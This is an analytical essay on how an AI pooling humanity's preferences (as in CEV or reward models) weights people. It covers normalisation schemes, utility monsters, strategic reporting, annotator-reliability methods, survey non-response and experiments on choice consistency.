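*Normalisation* means putting different people's strengths of preference on one scale. Range normalisation sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Variance normalisation rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, the average squared distance from that person's mean. A vote budget gives everyone the same number of points to spend on the issues they care about. The alternative is to use raw strength, which assumes that people's feelings have a true common unit and that the AI can find it.

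Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no issues, each equally likely to go either way. Ines cares equally about all ten. Tom cares only about the first, and he and Ines disagree about it.

Under range normalisation, Ines scores 1 if she gets her way on everything, so each issue is worth 0.1 to her. The first issue is worth 1 to Tom, so he outweighs her on it by 10 to 1. A linear budget of 100 points each has the same effect if both divide their points in proportion to how much they care, because Ines puts 10 points on each issue and Tom puts all 100 on the first.

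Variance normalisation is less extreme. An issue worth *g* that goes a person's way half the time adds *g*²/4 to the variance of their utility. The variances of independent issues add up, so Ines's variance is 10*g*²/4. If Tom's issue is worth *G* to him, his variance is *G*²/4. Normalisation makes the two variances equal, so *G* is √10 times *g* and Tom outweighs Ines by about 3.2 to 1.

Quadratic voting gives the same ratio. People again have equal budgets, but casting *n* votes on one issue uses *n*² points. Ines's 10 points per issue give her about 3.2 votes on each, and Tom's 100 points give him 10 votes on his. The two methods agree because each fixes the sum of the squares of a person's weights across issues, whereas range normalisation and a linear budget fix the sum of the weights themselves.

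| Scale | Ines on the first issue | Tom on the first issue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw strength, if both care equally about it | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Range normalisation | 0.1 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Linear budget of 100 points | 10 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Variance normalisation (Ines set to 1) | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Quadratic voting with 100 points | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 to 1 |

The gap widens as the number of issues grows. If Ines cared equally about 100 issues, Tom would outweigh her by 100 to 1 under range normalisation and by 10 to 1 under variance normalisation.

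In return, Tom has no say on the other nine issues, so one can call the arrangement fair. It looks less fair when many people share the same single concern. If 100 people like Ines all oppose a group of people like Tom on his issue, the group needs 11 members to win under range normalisation and 32 under variance normalisation.

The first row of the table shows that Tom can have an advantage without caring about the issue any more than Ines does. Normalisation measures what share of a person's *own* concern goes to an issue, so someone with few concerns can give each a larger share. This favours people with narrow concerns, which may count against reflective people if thinking about many questions leads them to care about many. But reflection can also convince someone that one cause matters far more than everything else. Whether educated or reflective people report stronger preferences is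 an empirical question.

A person with a clear priority also loses less than Ines does. If Ines cared five times as much about the first issue as about each of the others, Tom's advantage would fall to 2.8 to 1 under range normalisation and to less than 1.2 to 1 under variance normalisation. So under variance normalisation, people who spread their concern evenly lose the most.

### Utility monsters

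The usual objection to adding up raw strengths is the *utility monster*, a person whose preferences are so intense that they outweigh everyone else's combined. If Tom's feelings were a billion times as strong as other people's, the AI would have to arrange the world to suit him.

One reply to the utility monster, made on LessWrong, is to multiply its utility by a small coefficient. Yudkowsky, commenting on the post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money, which would leave no monsters. The equal budgets matter because, as Pivato notes, ordinary bids favour the rich, to whom each dollar tends to mean less. Both replies amount to normalisation, which ignores differences in overall intensity, so a person who really did feel everything more deeply would get no extra weight.

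They also leave open which normalisation to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour normalising by variance. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for a group of people. In one of their cases, Sophie has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad by the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are by the utilitarian one. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

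Under the absolutist theory, almost everything falls into one of two levels, as it does for Tom. Most of Ines's outcomes lie in the middle, since only 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations give her everything or nothing. Range normalisation sets her scale by those two extremes.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want each theory to have "equal say", which they define as equal distance from complete indifference between the options. This leads to variance normalisation if distance is measured in a straight line, or to range normalisation if distance is the largest deviation on any single option. They also argue from voting power, which counts both how often a little extra support would change a decision and how much that change would matter. This argument also favours variance normalisation, and they tentatively conclude that it is the best of the statistical methods.

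Cederborg replies that variance normalisation can itself let one person outweigh everyone else. He imagines a person who wants exactly one outcome and finds all the others equally bad. Suppose the AI considers 10²² outcomes and weights them equally. This person's utility is the same for all but one of them, so its variance is tiny, and normalisation stretches the gap between that outcome and the rest to about 10¹¹ standard deviations. If eight billion other people each rate his outcome ten standard deviations below their own favourite, their objections add up to only 8 × 10¹⁰, and he wins. Tom's gap is just 2 standard deviations, because half of all outcomes satisfy him.

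Real people are unlikely to be so particular. The AI could also group outcomes that differ only in trivial details, so that many of them would suit this person. Range normalisation would prevent this problem entirely, since his single preference could never count for more than 1. But range normalisation gives the absurd answer in Sophie's case, so neither statistic gives everyone an equal say for every pattern of preferences.

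### Exaggerated and manufactured preferences

If a rule relies on what people report, they may gain by exaggerating. Suppose someone's utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 and 0, and they fear that the middle option will beat their favourite. Under range normalisation, they can report 1, 0 and 0, which doubles the gap between those two options without narrowing the gap between their favourite and the worst. Under variance normalisation, the same false report widens the first gap from 1.2 standard deviations to 2.1 but narrows the second from 2.4 to 2.1. This trade-off discourages exaggeration, but it reliably encourages honesty only if people agree about how likely the outcomes are.

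The best way to use a budget of points also depends on the voting rule. With linear points, someone who cares slightly more about one issue than the others does best to put everything on it, if an extra point is equally likely to be decisive on any issue. Under quadratic voting, the first vote on an issue takes 1 point and the tenth takes 19, so voters do best to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue. People who understand these incentives can do better than people who simply report what they want, so capability could bring influence.

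If the AI could read preferences directly, CEV would avoid false reports, but people could still try to change their own or others' preferences. Commenters on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* pointed out that people would have a large incentive to become utility monsters, and that someone might brainwash a group into becoming them. Another hoped that extrapolating only people who existed before the AI would prevent this. That restriction would stop people from creating new supporters afterwards, but they would still have an incentive to shape existing people's desires beforehand.

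### Which options count

Normalised strength depends on which options are on the list. If the only issue is the one Tom and Ines disagree about, it makes up each person's whole range, and they count equally. Adding the other nine issues gives Tom his 10-to-1 advantage, though nobody's feelings about the first issue have changed.

The kindergarten case shows why a rule may still need a long list of options. If X and Y are the only options, range normalisation gives each child a 1 for the preferred option and a 0 for the other, so X wins by four to one. Peitler and Schlag therefore add four conceivable but unavailable options, and in each one a different one of the four children who prefer X dies. Those children's utilities then run from 0 for their own death to 1 for having 1,001 toys, and 1,000 toys might score 0.999. Y then wins, with a total of almost 5 against 4 for X.

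Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, show how hard this dependence is to avoid. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining people's *rankings* can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that preferences about unavailable options must not affect the choice among available ones. Paul Samuelson conjectured that this would remain impossible even if the rule also used strength of preference. Schmeidler and Kalai proved this for continuous rules, roughly those where tiny changes in preferences do not cause jumps in the result, and showed that the conjecture fails without continuity.

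*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* presents the result as an obstacle to CEV. Commenters replied that adding up normalised utilities breaks only the condition about outside options, because removing an option changes people's scales. One also questioned the paper's definition of continuity. Adding raw strengths avoids the theorem if people's utilities share a unit, but then utility monsters become a problem again.

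The kindergarten case suggests that breaking the condition is sometimes right. Peitler and Schlag show that if we relax it slightly, while keeping the AI rational, impartial and responsive to unanimous preferences, the only possible rule is to add up utilities after range normalisation over all possible options. If we instead relax the requirement that removing an available option does not change how the others compare, we get range normalisation over the available options only.

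A designer might prefer the shorter list because it protects people like Ines, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that normalising each decision separately can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Separate normalisation also prevents people from treating some decisions as more important than others, which counting strength was meant to allow. An AI planning for humanity's whole future would have to consider an enormous number of possible issues, and the more of them a person cared about, the less weight that person would have on each.

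### People who want to harm others

Measures of a preference's strength don't reflect what the preference is for. Cederborg shows that this can be dangerous in the parliamentary version of CEV, where delegates bargain on people's behalf. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea of such a parliament for moral theories. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the vote, although no lottery takes place. This protects minorities because even a small group might win a lottery, which gives the majority a reason to make concessions.

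In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg points out that the majority would concede most to whoever threatened the worst outcome. His example is a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe everyone else deserves to suffer. Their delegates would vote for the maximum punishment unless the others agreed to a lesser one, which could still be horrific.

In a note in Arbital's article, Yudkowsky illustrates this objection with numbers. Suppose 1% of people want a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% value their own heaven at 1 and this hell at −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. They would do better to accept an outcome worth 0 to them, so the 1% can take the entire future. A reviewer of Cederborg's post noted that the problem can also arise in less extreme cases, such as five people dividing cake and spankings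 when one of them is a sadist.

Cederborg considers three repairs. Allowing only actions that make nobody worse off would leave the AI with no options, because in a large population any choice, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. Dropping the lottery would return power to a bare majority that wants to hurt the rest. He prefers a rule that ignores a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person agrees to let it count.

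His rule would stop the fanatics, but it depends on deciding whom a preference is *about*. The activists in Arbital's example want to protect animals by stopping certain people from doing as they please. If that counts as a preference about those people, they could veto it, and the minority would lose the protection that weighting by strength was meant to provide.

### Averaging people's preference parameters

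Even without threats or fanatics, adding up strengths of preference can leave a minority with less than its share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a method for turning millions of people's judgements about self-driving car accidents into one policy. The method gives each person a list of numbers showing how much each feature of an accident matters to them, and in which direction, and then averages the lists.

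Feffer and colleagues consider a majority and a minority whose members are identical within each group. They treat each group's list as an arrow of length 1, with the angle between the arrows measuring how much the groups disagree. The average lies between the two arrows, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle from the majority's arrow to the average, divided by the angle between the two arrows. A minority of 30% gets the following shares.

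| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |

At 180°, where the groups want exactly opposite things, the minority wins nothing.

Whether this is unfair depends on what the rule is for. Feffer and colleagues assume that cases vary equally in every direction, so giving every arrow the same length amounts to variance normalisation. A minority of 30% then wins a disputed case only if each of its members cares more than 7/3 times as much about it as each member of the majority. It can win fewer than 30% of cases and still win the ones that matter most to it. Weighting by strength therefore protects a minority whose priorities differ from the majority's, as the animal activists' do. When the two groups are directly opposed, however, both care equally about every case, so the majority wins them all.

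Dishonest reports make the minority's position worse. If the two groups' preferences are at 90° and the minority is honest, the majority can report an arrow turned about 25° further away from the minority's, and the average then matches the majority's true preferences exactly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. Sometimes there is no stable pair of reports, because one group can always gain by changing its own. Whenever a stable pair exists, the majority wins every disputed case.

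One alternative is random dictatorship, in which a person drawn at random decides. With a new draw for each case, the minority would win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But people who want to harm others would also get their turn to decide.

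## How consistent people gain weight without a rule that says so

Feffer and colleagues start with a list of numbers for every person, but an AI would usually have to infer those numbers from what people choose and say. This inference can give consistent people extra weight even if the designer wants everyone to count equally and writes no term for consistency into the rule.

### What a choice reveals

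Researchers often infer preferences from choices with the *logit model*. It assumes that people compare the utilities of two options, but that random noise disturbs the comparison. If a person values A above B by a gap of *g*, and *τ* is the amount of noise in their choices, they choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*τ*)).

A person with no preference chooses A half the time. The probability rises to 73% if the gap equals the noise and to 95% if it is about three times the noise.

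The formula depends only on the ratio of gap to noise. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 10 with noise of 10, so someone who picks A 73% of the time may care little and choose carefully, or care a great deal and choose erratically. Observing more of these choices gives a more exact ratio but doesn't separate the gap from the noise. If a person's noise stays constant, their choices among other options can show that one of their gaps is twice another, but not how either compares with someone else's gap. Harsanyi's theorem left people's utilities without a common unit, and we can't derive one from choices alone.

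Suppose 60% of a population prefer A but choose it only 60% of the time, while the other 40% prefer B and choose it 95% of the time. A then receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38 of all choices. Anyone who pools the choices and ranks the options by popularity will put B first, although most people prefer A.

Each member of the majority moves A's share only 10 percentage points above an even split, while each member of the minority moves it 45 points below. A consistent chooser therefore has 4.5 times the influence of an inconsistent one, and B would still come first if its supporters made up only 19% of the population. In the swap test, the two groups exchange what they want but keep their habits of choosing. A's share becomes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62, so the consistent group's preferred option wins again.

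Whether the majority has a complaint depends on why it chooses A only 60% of the time. Two explanations fit the data equally well.

| Explanation | Majority's gap and noise | Minority's gap and noise | Total strength for A | Total strength for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 0.405 and 1 | 2.944 and 1 | 60 × 0.405 = 24.3 | 40 × 2.944 = 117.8 |
| Equal strength | 1 and 2.47 | 1 and 0.34 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 |

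If everyone's choices are equally noisy, the minority cares roughly seven times as much per person, and B is the right result for a rule that counts strength of preference. If everyone cares equally, A is the right result whether the rule counts strength of preference or number of people, and the minority wins only because its members choose more consistently.

Even when noise is equal, pooling measures strength of preference poorly, because a person's pull levels off as their preference gets stronger. Someone with a gap of 10 cares more than three times as much as someone with a gap of 2.944 but has only 11% more pull, since nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. This limits the influence of utility monsters, but it also limits the protection for a minority with a great deal at stake, so pooled choices are a poor substitute for the deliberate strength weighting in Arbital's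 article.

### Reward models

Companies that train language models already pool choices in this way. They hire annotators to compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers annotators pick, and the companies then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, the logit model with the noise set to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. According to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), it was originally a way to rank competitors in sports. Unlike a sports result, the result of a comparison between two answers depends on the person judging them.

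*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formalises the standard procedure. Each annotator has a probability of preferring one answer to another. Averaging these probabilities gives a pooled win probability, and the procedure fits a single reward function to it. With two answers and a pooled probability of *p*, the best fit sets the difference between their scores to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the example, this is log(0.38/0.62), or −0.49, so B scores higher. If the company then trained its language model to fully maximise the score, the model would always produce B, even though most people prefer the other answer.

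The learning procedure may be unable to detect that the population is divided. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each annotator as having a separate reward function, but the algorithm receives only the comparisons, without information about who made them. It therefore cannot distinguish the divided population from a uniform one in which everyone slightly prefers B and chooses it 62% of the time.

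The usual tests of a reward model would not reveal the problem either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking, among other things, how well the model predicts comparisons it did not see in training. A model that ranks B first predicts 62% of them correctly, and one that ranks A first predicts 38%, so this check favours the model that matches the minority's preference.

A model can predict a population's overall preferences accurately while making large errors about everyone in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of methods for representing disagreement, gives a hypothetical example with two equally large groups. One prefers option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still correctly predicts 50% overall.

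This doesn't show that the annotators who gain weight are more capable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions annotators who prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, and others who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without having thought about the content. An annotator who weighs accuracy against kindness each time may choose less predictably and so get less weight.

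### Weighting annotators by agreement

When some annotators are careless, researchers often estimate each one's reliability. A standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes it as estimating the true label of every item and the reliability of every annotator together, assuming that annotators err independently. The method can start by taking the majority's answer to each question as correct. It then works out how often each annotator gives that answer, re-estimates the correct answers with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If each annotator has a single error rate and the possible answers are equally likely beforehand, each annotator's weight is the log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) of the log-odds rule.

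This can work well if a correct answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests the method in simulations where 2 of 12 annotators are adversarial. In one setting, the method recovers 88.2% of the labels, compared with 81.2% for a majority vote. Without the adversarial annotators, its advantage shrinks to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. *VGGSounder* (2025) uses the method to decide which labels apply to the sound and the picture of video clips. Unreliable annotators lose weight automatically, while in-house experts are deliberately given extra weight from the first round, a choice readers can object to.

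When applied to preferences, the same method can make a majority's votes count against the majority. Suppose 100 annotators each compare many pairs of answers, and each pair contains a short answer and a detailed one. Sixty annotators prefer short answers and choose them 60% of the time. Forty prefer detailed answers and choose them 95% of the time. On a typical pair, the detailed answer wins by 62 votes to 38, so the method treats it as correct.

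By that standard, the 40 are right 95% of the time and get a weight of 2.94 each. The 60 are right only 40% of the time and get −0.41. Because their weight is negative, the method counts each of their votes for a short answer as evidence for the detailed one. Simple pooling at least recorded that short answers got 38% of the votes. After weighting, the method gives the detailed answer a probability close to 1 of being correct in every pair.

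The data fit the opposite conclusion equally well, in which short answers are always correct, the 60 are right 60% of the time and the 40 are right only 5% of the time. Which conclusion the method reaches depends on its starting point, and starting from a majority vote favours the consistent group.

Some methods adapt this idea to reward learning. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley–Terry model in which all annotators share one set of scores. Each annotator has a "trust" or "rationality" number that multiplies the difference between two scores. The number is positive for a reliable annotator, zero for an uninformative one, and negative for one who systematically reports the reverse of what the scores imply. One such model can detect and correct reversed answers from malicious annotators, but an annotator who sincerely wants the opposite gives the same answers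 as a malicious one. In the example, if the 40 have a trust of 1, the 60 get −0.14.

In these models, consistency therefore helps only people on the winning side. If the 60 chose short answers 95% of the time, they would win, and the method would reverse the votes of the 40. A steady dissenter would then do worse than a hesitant one, since choosing detailed answers 95% of the time would give a weight of −2.94, while choosing them 60% of the time would give −0.41. Under simple pooling, by contrast, a reflective person gains influence from a steady view whatever the view is.

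The terms used in this research tend to present hesitation as a fault in the worker. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) scores each annotator from 0 for random labelling to 1 for the ideal, and interprets the score as commitment to the task. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and "worker competence" together, because the classical model ignores differences between workers. An annotator who finds two answers about equally good may look much like one who clicks at random.

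*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes a different view of subjective tasks, such as judging whether language is offensive. Because these tasks often have no single correct label, the paper recommends considering minority opinions when assessing an annotator's quality. One suggestion is to give higher quality scores to annotators from minority groups, which would also weight people unequally, though by deliberate choice.

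### People who give no clear answer

A person who gives no answer does not affect the result. Krell notes in *Silent Identities* that analyses of surveys often remove responses such as "don't know" and "not sure". Removal gives these people a weight of zero on that question. An analyst who then presents the remaining percentages as the view of the whole population assumes that the missing people would have split in the same way as everyone else.

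Adam Berinsky's article *Silent Voices* (2002) examines American opinion on social welfare policy. He finds that the natural supporters of the welfare state, economically disadvantaged people and supporters of political equality, have more difficulty forming coherent and consistent opinions on welfare policy than people with more politically relevant resources. He attributes this both to unequal resources and to the wider political culture around welfare. Polls that count only clear opinions therefore risk understating support for welfare programmes. Berinsky calls the general problem "exclusion bias", a term quoted in a 2005 review of his 2004 book, also called *Silent Voices*.

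In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) used data from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys, to simulate how a "fully informed" public would have answered policy questions, and compared the results with the actual answers. He concludes that the public's low and uneven political knowledge often causes surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society.

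Consistent people gain weight from other people's random answers as well as their missing ones. According to *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, ill-informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do answer. A small group with many well-informed members can then noticeably shift the totals on questions that depend on information. Informed people also tend to be affluent, so polls can overstate economically conservative opinion.

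Both mechanisms can operate on the same question. To show how their effects combine, suppose that in the earlier example 40% of the people who prefer A say they don't know, compared with 10% of those who prefer B.

| What happens | A's share of the answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone answers and chooses what they prefer | 60% |
| Some say "don't know", and the rest choose what they prefer | 50% |
| Everyone answers, with noisy choices | 38% |
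| Some say "don't know", and the rest make noisy choices | 32.5% |

Exclusion alone produces a tie, because 36 people remain on each side. Noise alone reverses the result, and adding exclusion makes B look like the choice of a two-thirds majority. A reversal requires an opposing group that answers more often or more steadily. If everyone preferred A, exclusion would leave A with all the remaining answers, and noise would only reduce its share to 60%.

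The harm of leaving out people who answer "don't know" depends on why they gave that answer. If they have no settled preference, as with Yudkowsky's spread, the count loses little on that question. But Berinsky argued in an earlier article that some people abstain because of social pressure in the interview, where an honest answer might make them look bad. Excluding these people leaves a preference they do hold out of the count.

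Other people may not feel entitled to an opinion. *The willingness to state an opinion* uses survey questions as a test because answering takes little effort, and finds that people with lower incomes are more likely to say "don't know". It draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that income affects whether people see themselves as legitimate sources of political opinions. If so, an AI that counted only clearly stated wishes would give extra weight to self-assurance as well as to knowledge or careful thought.

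Question design also affects how many people drop out. Earlier research held that offering a "don't know" option shrinks the usable sample without improving the answers. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, contend that the option can have other important effects too. An AI would face a similar decision when setting how certain it must be to count a preference as known. A strict threshold would work like a prominent "don't know" option, except that the AI would select it on the person's behalf.

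### When a planner must ignore someone

Some theorems in economics show that even a designer who hears from everybody may have to leave some people out. In these theorems, a social planner ranks policies for a group whose members are unsure how likely various events are. Each member has a precise utility function and a set of probability estimates they find plausible. They judge one policy at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under *every* estimate in the set. If some estimates favour one policy and some favour the other, they reserve judgement. People with a wide range of estimates are therefore often unable to rank two policies, unlike people with a single estimate, who always can.

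The *Pareto principle* requires the planner to judge one policy at least as good as another whenever everybody in the group does. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, restate a 2016 proof by Danan and colleagues that the utility of a planner who follows this principle must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The planner must also use only probability estimates that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. If no estimate is plausible to everybody, at least one person must get a weight of zero.

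For example, suppose Ann puts the chance of a drought somewhere between 20% and 80%, Bob puts it between 30% and 50%, and Carla puts it at exactly 90%. The planner can give weight to both Ann and Bob by using an estimate between 30% and 50%, but must then ignore Carla. The alternative is to count Carla alone, and the theorem does not determine whom the planner should drop. Because people are dropped for disagreeing with others, those with wide ranges are less likely to be dropped, as their ranges are more likely to overlap with other people's.

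It assumes that the planner's preferences have the same form as everyone else's, and that for each person, some pair of outcomes matters only to that person. The second assumption ensures that people's tastes differ.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows people to find some estimates more plausible than others, instead of sorting them into plausible and implausible. This makes the condition stricter, because the planner can give people positive weight together only if they share an estimate that each considers *most* plausible. If Ann's best guess is 50% and Bob's is 51%, the planner must ignore one of them, even if each regards the other's guess as almost equally good. Here again, people are excluded because they disagree, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them is excluded.

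Imprecision excludes people under a different principle, which Kurata and Nakamura call Pareto\*. It says that if *nobody* judges one policy at least as good as another, the planner must not do so either. They introduce it to respect people who withhold judgement, since the ordinary principle takes no account of agreement that includes them. But with the same two assumptions as before, they prove that only two arrangements satisfy Pareto\*:

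- Everyone with a positive weight holds the same single, precise probability estimate, and everyone else has a weight of zero.
- One person, who may hold a range of estimates, has all the weight.

A principle meant to respect hesitant people therefore prevents the planner from counting any of them, except as a dictator. Two people with different precise estimates still cannot both count, but agreement no longer helps imprecise people, even if they all hold the same range.

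Kurata and Nakamura show why with an example. The status quo gives Ann and Bob a utility of 0 each, while the effect of a reform depends on world events. In state 1, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70. In state 2, it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the probability of state 1 is between 20% and 80%. At 80%, Ann's expected utility from the reform is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so she can't judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Bob can't either, because his expected utility from the reform is 10 at 20%.

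Under Pareto\*, the planner then cannot judge the status quo at least as good as the reform. But the reform's utilities sum to −40 in each state, so a planner who weights Ann and Bob equally must prefer the status quo whatever the probabilities. The same conflict arises for every division of weight between 30–70 and 70–30, and other policies rule out the more unequal divisions. The "agreement" between Ann and Bob resembles the one between Laura and Ray in Hill's central bank example, because it depends on opposite disagreements that cancel out. Ann is thinking of the case where state 1 is likely, and Bob of the case where it is not.

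The people who keep their weight under Pareto\* have precise probabilities, but they need not be capable. Someone who has studied the evidence on droughts may give a wider range of probabilities than someone who has never questioned a first guess, so the theorem could favour overconfident people over careful ones. If extrapolation gave everyone the same precise probabilities, the theorem would exclude nobody.

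Designers can avoid forced exclusion by applying the two principles only when people agree about which outcomes are better. Suppose the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, so it is worth accepting only if state 1 is at least 70% likely. Ann puts the probability of state 1 between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. A planner who adopted Ann's highest estimate, 80%, would accept the reform anyway. The restricted version of ordinary Pareto allows this, but the restricted version of Pareto\* does not, because it requires the planner to consider at least one estimate between 30% and 60%.

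Under the restricted principles, the planner can give everyone's tastes a positive weight, even if their beliefs are imprecise or don't overlap. The principles don't require this, so a designer could still set somebody's weight to zero. If everyone agrees about the outcomes but nobody can say which of two policies is better, the principles require the planner to leave the policies unranked too, and an AI that had to choose between them would need a further rule.

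## Who has the stronger, steadier and more consistent preferences

Noisy choices, missing answers and imprecise beliefs can all reduce the weight a person's preferences get. That favours capable people only if their preferences are steadier, clearer or firmer than other people's. Berinsky's and Althaus's work suggests that people with more political resources and knowledge give clear answers more often. The evidence on steadiness and firmness is uneven, and capable people may report weaker preferences than others do.

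All of this evidence concerns people with their present knowledge and habits. A rule like CEV's would apply to what they would want after extrapolation, which no experiment has observed.

### Consistency of choice

Economists can test whether someone's choices contradict each other without knowing what the person wants. Suppose someone divides points between two accounts, X and Y, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. At first they can have up to 100 points in X, up to 50 in Y, or any mixture on the straight line between those limits. They choose 20 in X and 40 in Y. Then the limits are reversed, and they choose 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each time, they could have had the mixture they chose the other time, with a fifth of the budget left over. If they want more points rather than fewer, no single ranking of the mixtures can explain both choices.

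The usual consistency score depends on how much a person's budgets must shrink before all such contradictions disappear. In the example they must shrink by 20%, so the score is 0.8. A person who never contradicts themselves scores 1.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 of these choices online to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant received real money for one randomly selected choice. The average consistency score was 0.881. People with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than people with more, people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes, and women scored 2.4 points lower than men. The largest gap was by age, with older people scoring 5.1 points lower than younger people.

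If education is a fair stand-in for capability, more capable people score higher, but the groups overlap a lot. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, judging by figures in Choi and colleagues' analysis of wealth, so the education gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the more educated group would be more consistent than a random person from the less educated group about 56% of the time.

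The extra influence such a gap would bring depends on the size of the penalty. Under the exponential formula that Collins and colleagues tested, where *d* is the distance from a perfect score, the more consistent of two people whose scores differ by 0.026 gets 30% more weight if the penalty β is 10, and more than 13 times as much weight if β is 100. The age gap is about twice as large, so at either setting the rule would favour the young over the old more than it would favour the more educated over the less educated.

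Choi and colleagues also had scores for 467 of the participants on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures reasoning with three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. The correlation between these scores and consistency was 0.193, so the better reasoner in a random pair would again be the more consistent chooser only about 56% of the time. A three-question test is a rough measure, so the true relation may be stronger.

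Three other findings make the score a doubtful measure of a person's general quality as a chooser:

- Of the participants, 624 had also taken part in a different experiment on risk, which estimated how often each person chose at random. The two measures of consistency had a correlation of only 0.178. A person who loses weight on one test might easily keep it on another.
- Someone who puts every point into account X, whatever the terms, gets a perfect score. Twenty-nine participants did almost exactly this, even though the rule often meant choosing the account in which points were more expensive, when both were equally likely to pay.
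- People who took longer over their choices were no more consistent. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.075.

A partial remedy for the second problem is to add an imaginary mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and score the real and imaginary choices together. The two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so a sensible chooser should treat them alike. Under this scoring, someone who always picks X appears to contradict themselves constantly. The average score falls from 0.881 to 0.733, and the differences between groups remain similar. However, the remedy needs a standard for what counts as sensible, which is much easier to find for two identical accounts than for most of the things people care about.

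The score seems to capture something that matters outside the experiment. Among 517 households, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better decision-making. But a weighting rule that rewarded this kind of consistency would tend to give wealthier people more weight, even among people with the same schooling and income.

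### Larger differences on harder questions

*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) reports a larger difference, using a simpler test. The participants were 1,066 trainee lorry drivers at a large American company, and the main measure of ability was a non-verbal intelligence test in which people complete patterns. In one task, each person chose repeatedly between the same lottery and a fixed payment that rose with each choice. Anyone who switches from the lottery to the payment should not switch back as the payment rises. In another task, people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, and the same logic applied.

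People in the highest quarter of test scores were about 25% more likely to choose consistently in the lottery task than people in the lowest quarter, and about 15% more likely in the task about waiting. The differences remained after Burks and colleagues adjusted for age, race, schooling, income and personality. A rule that discarded everyone who contradicted themselves would therefore remove more people from the bottom quarter than from the top, and the imbalance would be larger for questions about risk than for questions about waiting.

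Burks and colleagues suggest that choices between certain payments are simpler than choices that involve a lottery. If so, part of the gap in consistency between people with high and low scores comes from the difficulty of the question. People with low scores become inconsistent sooner as options get more complicated, so an assessor who asks in simpler terms should find them more consistent. But the questions an AI would have to ask about humanity's future are considerably harder than a choice between a lottery and a fixed sum.

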